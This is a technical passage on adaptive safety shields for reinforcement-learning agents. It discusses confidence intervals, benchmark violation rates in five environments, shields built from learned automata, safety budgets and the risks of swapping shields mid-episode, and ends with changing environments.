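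Two further features of the shield make the intervals less informative about the probability of an accident. The shield allows an action if the worst-case probability of a violation within the next 100 steps is at most θ = 0.05. If no action qualifies, it allows every action whose worst-case safety probability is within 0.01 of the best. When the table of counts is empty, nearly every action can have a worst-case safety probability close to zero. These actions are then all within 0.01 of the best, so the most pessimistic model can produce a shield that blocks almost nothing.

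The other feature is exploration: at each step, with probability 0.05, the agent picks a random action from all those available, including blocked ones. An aircraft episode in the tests ends after 20 steps, so about 64 percent of these episodes contain at least one random choice. The shield would have allowed some of these choices, but the bound θ + δ no longer covers the training episodes. It would need an additional term for the probability that the agent takes a blocked action.

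### Results in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues test 21 configurations and repeat each run 100 times. In the aircraft environment, the agent must avoid another plane that changes altitude at random. In "antlion", the agent walks around a predator and may slip towards it. "Sinkholes" is a gridworld with holes, and "crossroads" offers a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward. In "gravity", the agent collects checkpoints near a gravity well. For the default estimator, the table gives the mean probability that the final policy violates the specification in an episode, with the mean reward in brackets.

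| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 12.9% (14.94) | 8.3% (14.89) | 7.0% (14.72) |
| Antlion | 9.7% (−10.74) | 4.5% (5.27) | 4.0% (6.06) |
| Sinkholes | 5.4% (78.71) | 3.6% (57.05) | 3.6% (57.93) |
| Crossroads | 0.0% (5.12) | 0.0% (5.12) | 0.0% (5.12) |
| Gravity | 0.0% (−2.32) | 3.9% (8.27) | 8.2% (12.92) |

With the default of 1,000 episodes, the mean is below θ = 0.05 in four of the five environments. Shielding makes a large difference in the two environments where the rewards encourage dangerous behavior. Without a shield, the final policy violates the specification in 40.1 percent of episodes in "crossroads" and 99.2 percent in "gravity". With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the rate in "gravity" is 4.5 percent. In most environments, the adaptive shield leads to about as many violations during training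 as that shield does.

The aircraft result is above the threshold because the other plane's random movements take a lot of data to learn, so the shield mostly relies on its fallback rule. Frequent updates coincide with more violations in the aircraft environment but fewer in "gravity", so the table doesn't isolate the effect of looking at the data more often.

The horizon can matter more than the confidence intervals, because even perfect intervals would not correct a horizon that is too short. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the "crossroads" agent takes the risky road and violates the specification in 40.1 percent of episodes. With a horizon of 100 steps, it takes the safe road.

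These experiments measure safety and reward, but not coverage. Brorholt and colleagues do track the average distance between the true transition probabilities and those the shield uses, which falls most at the first update. But an interval can narrowly miss the true probability even when this distance is small. The researchers know the true probabilities in their benchmarks, so they could count the runs in which every interval contained the true value at every update. If none of 100 runs had a miss, the probability of at least one miss in a run would be at most about 3 percent in that environment, at 95 percent confidence.

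### Shields from learned automata

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the possible successors are known. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and colleagues have the program learn the model's structure as well as its probabilities. Their first shield allows every action. After a set number of episodes, the program reduces the recorded runs to their safety-relevant observations and arranges them in a tree, where runs with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges nodes whose futures don't differ significantly in a statistical test, and estimates transition probabilities from the frequencies on the remaining branches. It computes a new shield from this model and repeats the cycle, using all the data collected so far.

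The program treats the frequencies as exact, so it has no intervals that could contain the true probabilities. The states can also be wrong. With little data, a test may fail to distinguish a wet ledge from a dry one, and the program then merges the two into one state with an average slip probability. An interval around that average wouldn't protect a robot that crosses mostly in the rain.

Their threshold is also relative: the shield blocks an action if its probability of staying safe is below a fixed fraction λ of the best available. With λ = 0.9, if the safest action has a 0.5 probability of avoiding an accident, the shield also allows an action with a probability of 0.45. In slippery gridworlds, Tappler and colleagues find that the later shields prevent many violations. Their stated goal is to reduce violations during exploration, and their method does not limit how many remain.

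### A safety budget for the whole run

By contrast, *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for an entire run. Its shields control physical systems, such as a train that has to stop before a certain point but whose response to brake commands is partly unknown. An expert writes a controller that depends on bounds for the unknown quantities, and proves that the train always stops in time if the bounds are correct. The program tightens the bounds as it gathers noisy measurements, so the controller can let the train brake later.

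The designer sets a total error probability for the run, typically about one in a million. Each new bound uses up part of it, and the program skips an update if too little remains for it. Once the total is used up, the shield stops improving but still protects the train. Correct bounds rule out accidents altogether, so θ is in effect 0, and the guarantee for the whole run is also a guarantee that the run is free of accidents.

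Feng and colleagues impose two restrictions to keep each bound valid. The part of the agent that decides which measurements to combine and how much error probability to allocate may see which measurements exist but not their values. The program may use each measurement only once, because the train's next position may depend on earlier measurements and so reveal information about them.

This is sound, but it wastes data. If the program divides its measurements into ten equal batches and computes a bound from each, the margin for noise in each bound is √10, or about 3.2, times as large as it would be with all the data, even before the program divides the error probability among the bounds. A confidence sequence can reuse every measurement at every update, and a single error probability covers all the updates, however many there are. However, the method of Feng and colleagues can handle unknown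 functions, such as the changing slope of a track, which a finite table of counts can't represent.

### Swapping the shield in the middle of an episode

The calculation of θ + δ assumed that the shield stays fixed during an episode. If the program replaces it partway through, the risk can exceed θ even when every shield is sound. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this for environments whose transition probabilities are known exactly.

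Their smallest environment is roughly a corridor that leads to a left or a right room with probability 1/2 each. In either room, the robot can stop safely or take a shortcut that always ends in an accident. With θ = 0.5, a shield may allow the shortcut in either room, but not in both. If the program updates the shield after every step, it can end up permitting the shortcut in whichever room the robot enters. When the robot tries to take the shortcut in the left room, the program calculates that allowing it only there would be safe, and permits it. In another episode, it does the same for the right room. Each shield is safe on its own, but a robot that always tries to take the shortcut has an accident in every episode.

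Heck and colleagues avoid this by updating the shield only between episodes. Their online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions and records any others the agent selects. After the episode, it adds each recorded action if the enlarged shield is still safe as a whole. The shield therefore blocks a new action the first time the agent selects it, even if the action would have been acceptable.

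The same environment shows that no shield of their type can be safe and also allow every safe policy. Such a shield's decisions depend on what the agent chooses along the current path, but not on what it would have done in the other room. The violation budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this limitation by making the agent declare its plan. While still in the corridor, the agent must divide its budget of 0.5 between the rooms, for example 1 for the left and 0 for the right. If it then enters the right room, it has no budget for the shortcut.

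### Intersected intervals

The budget also makes it safe to swap shields within an episode. Let y be the remaining budget. Before each step, the agent assigns every possible successor s′ a budget v(s′) that is at least the worst-case risk β(s′). The shield accepts the action if the worst-case average of v(s′) is at most y. After the step, the remaining budget becomes v(s′) for the state reached.

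As long as the intervals contain the true probabilities, the budget doesn't rise on average, so it is a nonnegative supermartingale. It starts at θ, and it must be 1 in an unsafe state because β is 1 there. By Ville's inequality, it reaches 1 with probability at most θ. The argument applies to each step separately, so the intervals may change after any step and for any reason, as long as they remain correct and the robot keeps its old budget. If the intervals come from a confidence sequence, the probability of an accident in the episode is again at most θ + δ.

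The remaining danger is that the budget may no longer be enough. Suppose several robots pool their counts, and one with a budget of 0.10 stands on a rock that it can leave only by crossing the ledge. After 50 slips in 1,024 crossings, the straight-line bound gives an upper end of 0.0997. Another robot then slips, which raises the upper end to 0.1006 even though the ledge hasn't changed. The new shield finds no action within the budget.

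Intersecting each new interval with all earlier ones prevents this. The set of possible transition probabilities can then only shrink, so the worst case over the set cannot get worse and β cannot increase in any state. A budget that was at least β(s) before the swap is still at least β(s) afterwards. If the program stops value iteration early, rounding may leave the new β slightly higher in some states. The program can then take the smaller of the old and new values in each state, which is still a valid upper bound.

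For likelihood-ratio sets over whole distributions, the intersection can have an awkward shape, but the program doesn't have to compute it. If all the sets contain the true distribution, any one of them can certify that an action respects the budget. The program can therefore check a proposed action against the old set when the new one rejects it, or keep the old shield until the episode ends.

Feng and colleagues build the same principle into their proofs. Their program replaces a bound only with a tighter one, and the expert must show that tighter bounds never turn a state from safe to unsafe. The disadvantage is that a shield using intersected intervals doesn't withdraw a permission, however many slips follow, until the intersection becomes empty. A designer who wants to withdraw permissions on weaker evidence can do so between episodes, when no robot depends on its budget.

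### When the environment changes

When an intersection becomes empty, a change in the environment is often a more plausible explanation than chance, because chance alone would empty it with probability at most δ. In either case the program should stop relying on these intervals, return to the safest known actions and start a new record.

After a change, the tape argument fails because the outcome of a visit depends on when the visit takes place, so the fixed-sample intervals and grids that rely on it are no longer proven valid. The Gaussian average and the empirical Bernstein sequence remain valid, but only for the average slip probability over past crossings, as with hidden weather. The likelihood-ratio sets test each constant probability or distribution against the record, but none of these is correct throughout. Intersecting intervals is also no longer justified, because the average moves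 over time and intervals that were all correct when computed may have no value in common.

Suppose the slip probability is 0.05 for the first 10,000 crossings and then jumps to 0.20. At δ = 0.01, the untuned Gaussian average gives an upper end of about 0.071 just before the jump. After the jump, the earlier crossings keep the average low. If slips occur at their average rate, the upper end passes 0.10 only after about 2,580 more crossings and more than 500 slips. With intersected intervals, the upper end stays at 0.071, and the intersection becomes empty only after about 3,600 crossings and 700 slips. Intersecting the intervals therefore makes the shield slower to detect a change, although it protects the budget in a stable environment.

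A new sequence that ignores the old data reacts much faster. If the program happened to start one right after the jump, with only a hundredth of δ, its lower end would pass 0.071 after about 370 crossings. The designer can start such sequences regularly and use them as an alarm, which doesn't use up any of δ if it can only block actions.

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* claims that its method can adapt to changes in the environment. The version that Brorholt and colleagues use for their stable environments adapts slowly once it has a long record. After 500 slips in 10,000 crossings, the interval for the slip probability runs from 0.050 to 0.051. Another 100 crossings with 20 slips shift it only slightly, to a range of 0.051 to 0.052.

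To guarantee anything about the next crossing, the designer needs an assumption about how fast the environment can change. Feng and colleagues assume a maximum change per metre in the slope of a railway track, and their program loosens its bound as the train moves away from the last measurement. Suppose the slip probability at the ledge can rise by at most 0.00001 per crossing. After n crossings, the next slip probability then exceeds the average so far by at most 0.00001 × (n + 1)/2. The designer has to add this amount to the upper end of the interval, which adds about 0.005 after 1,024 crossings and 0.05 after 10,000. Beyond a certain age, old data widen the bound more than they narrow it, so the program should discard them.
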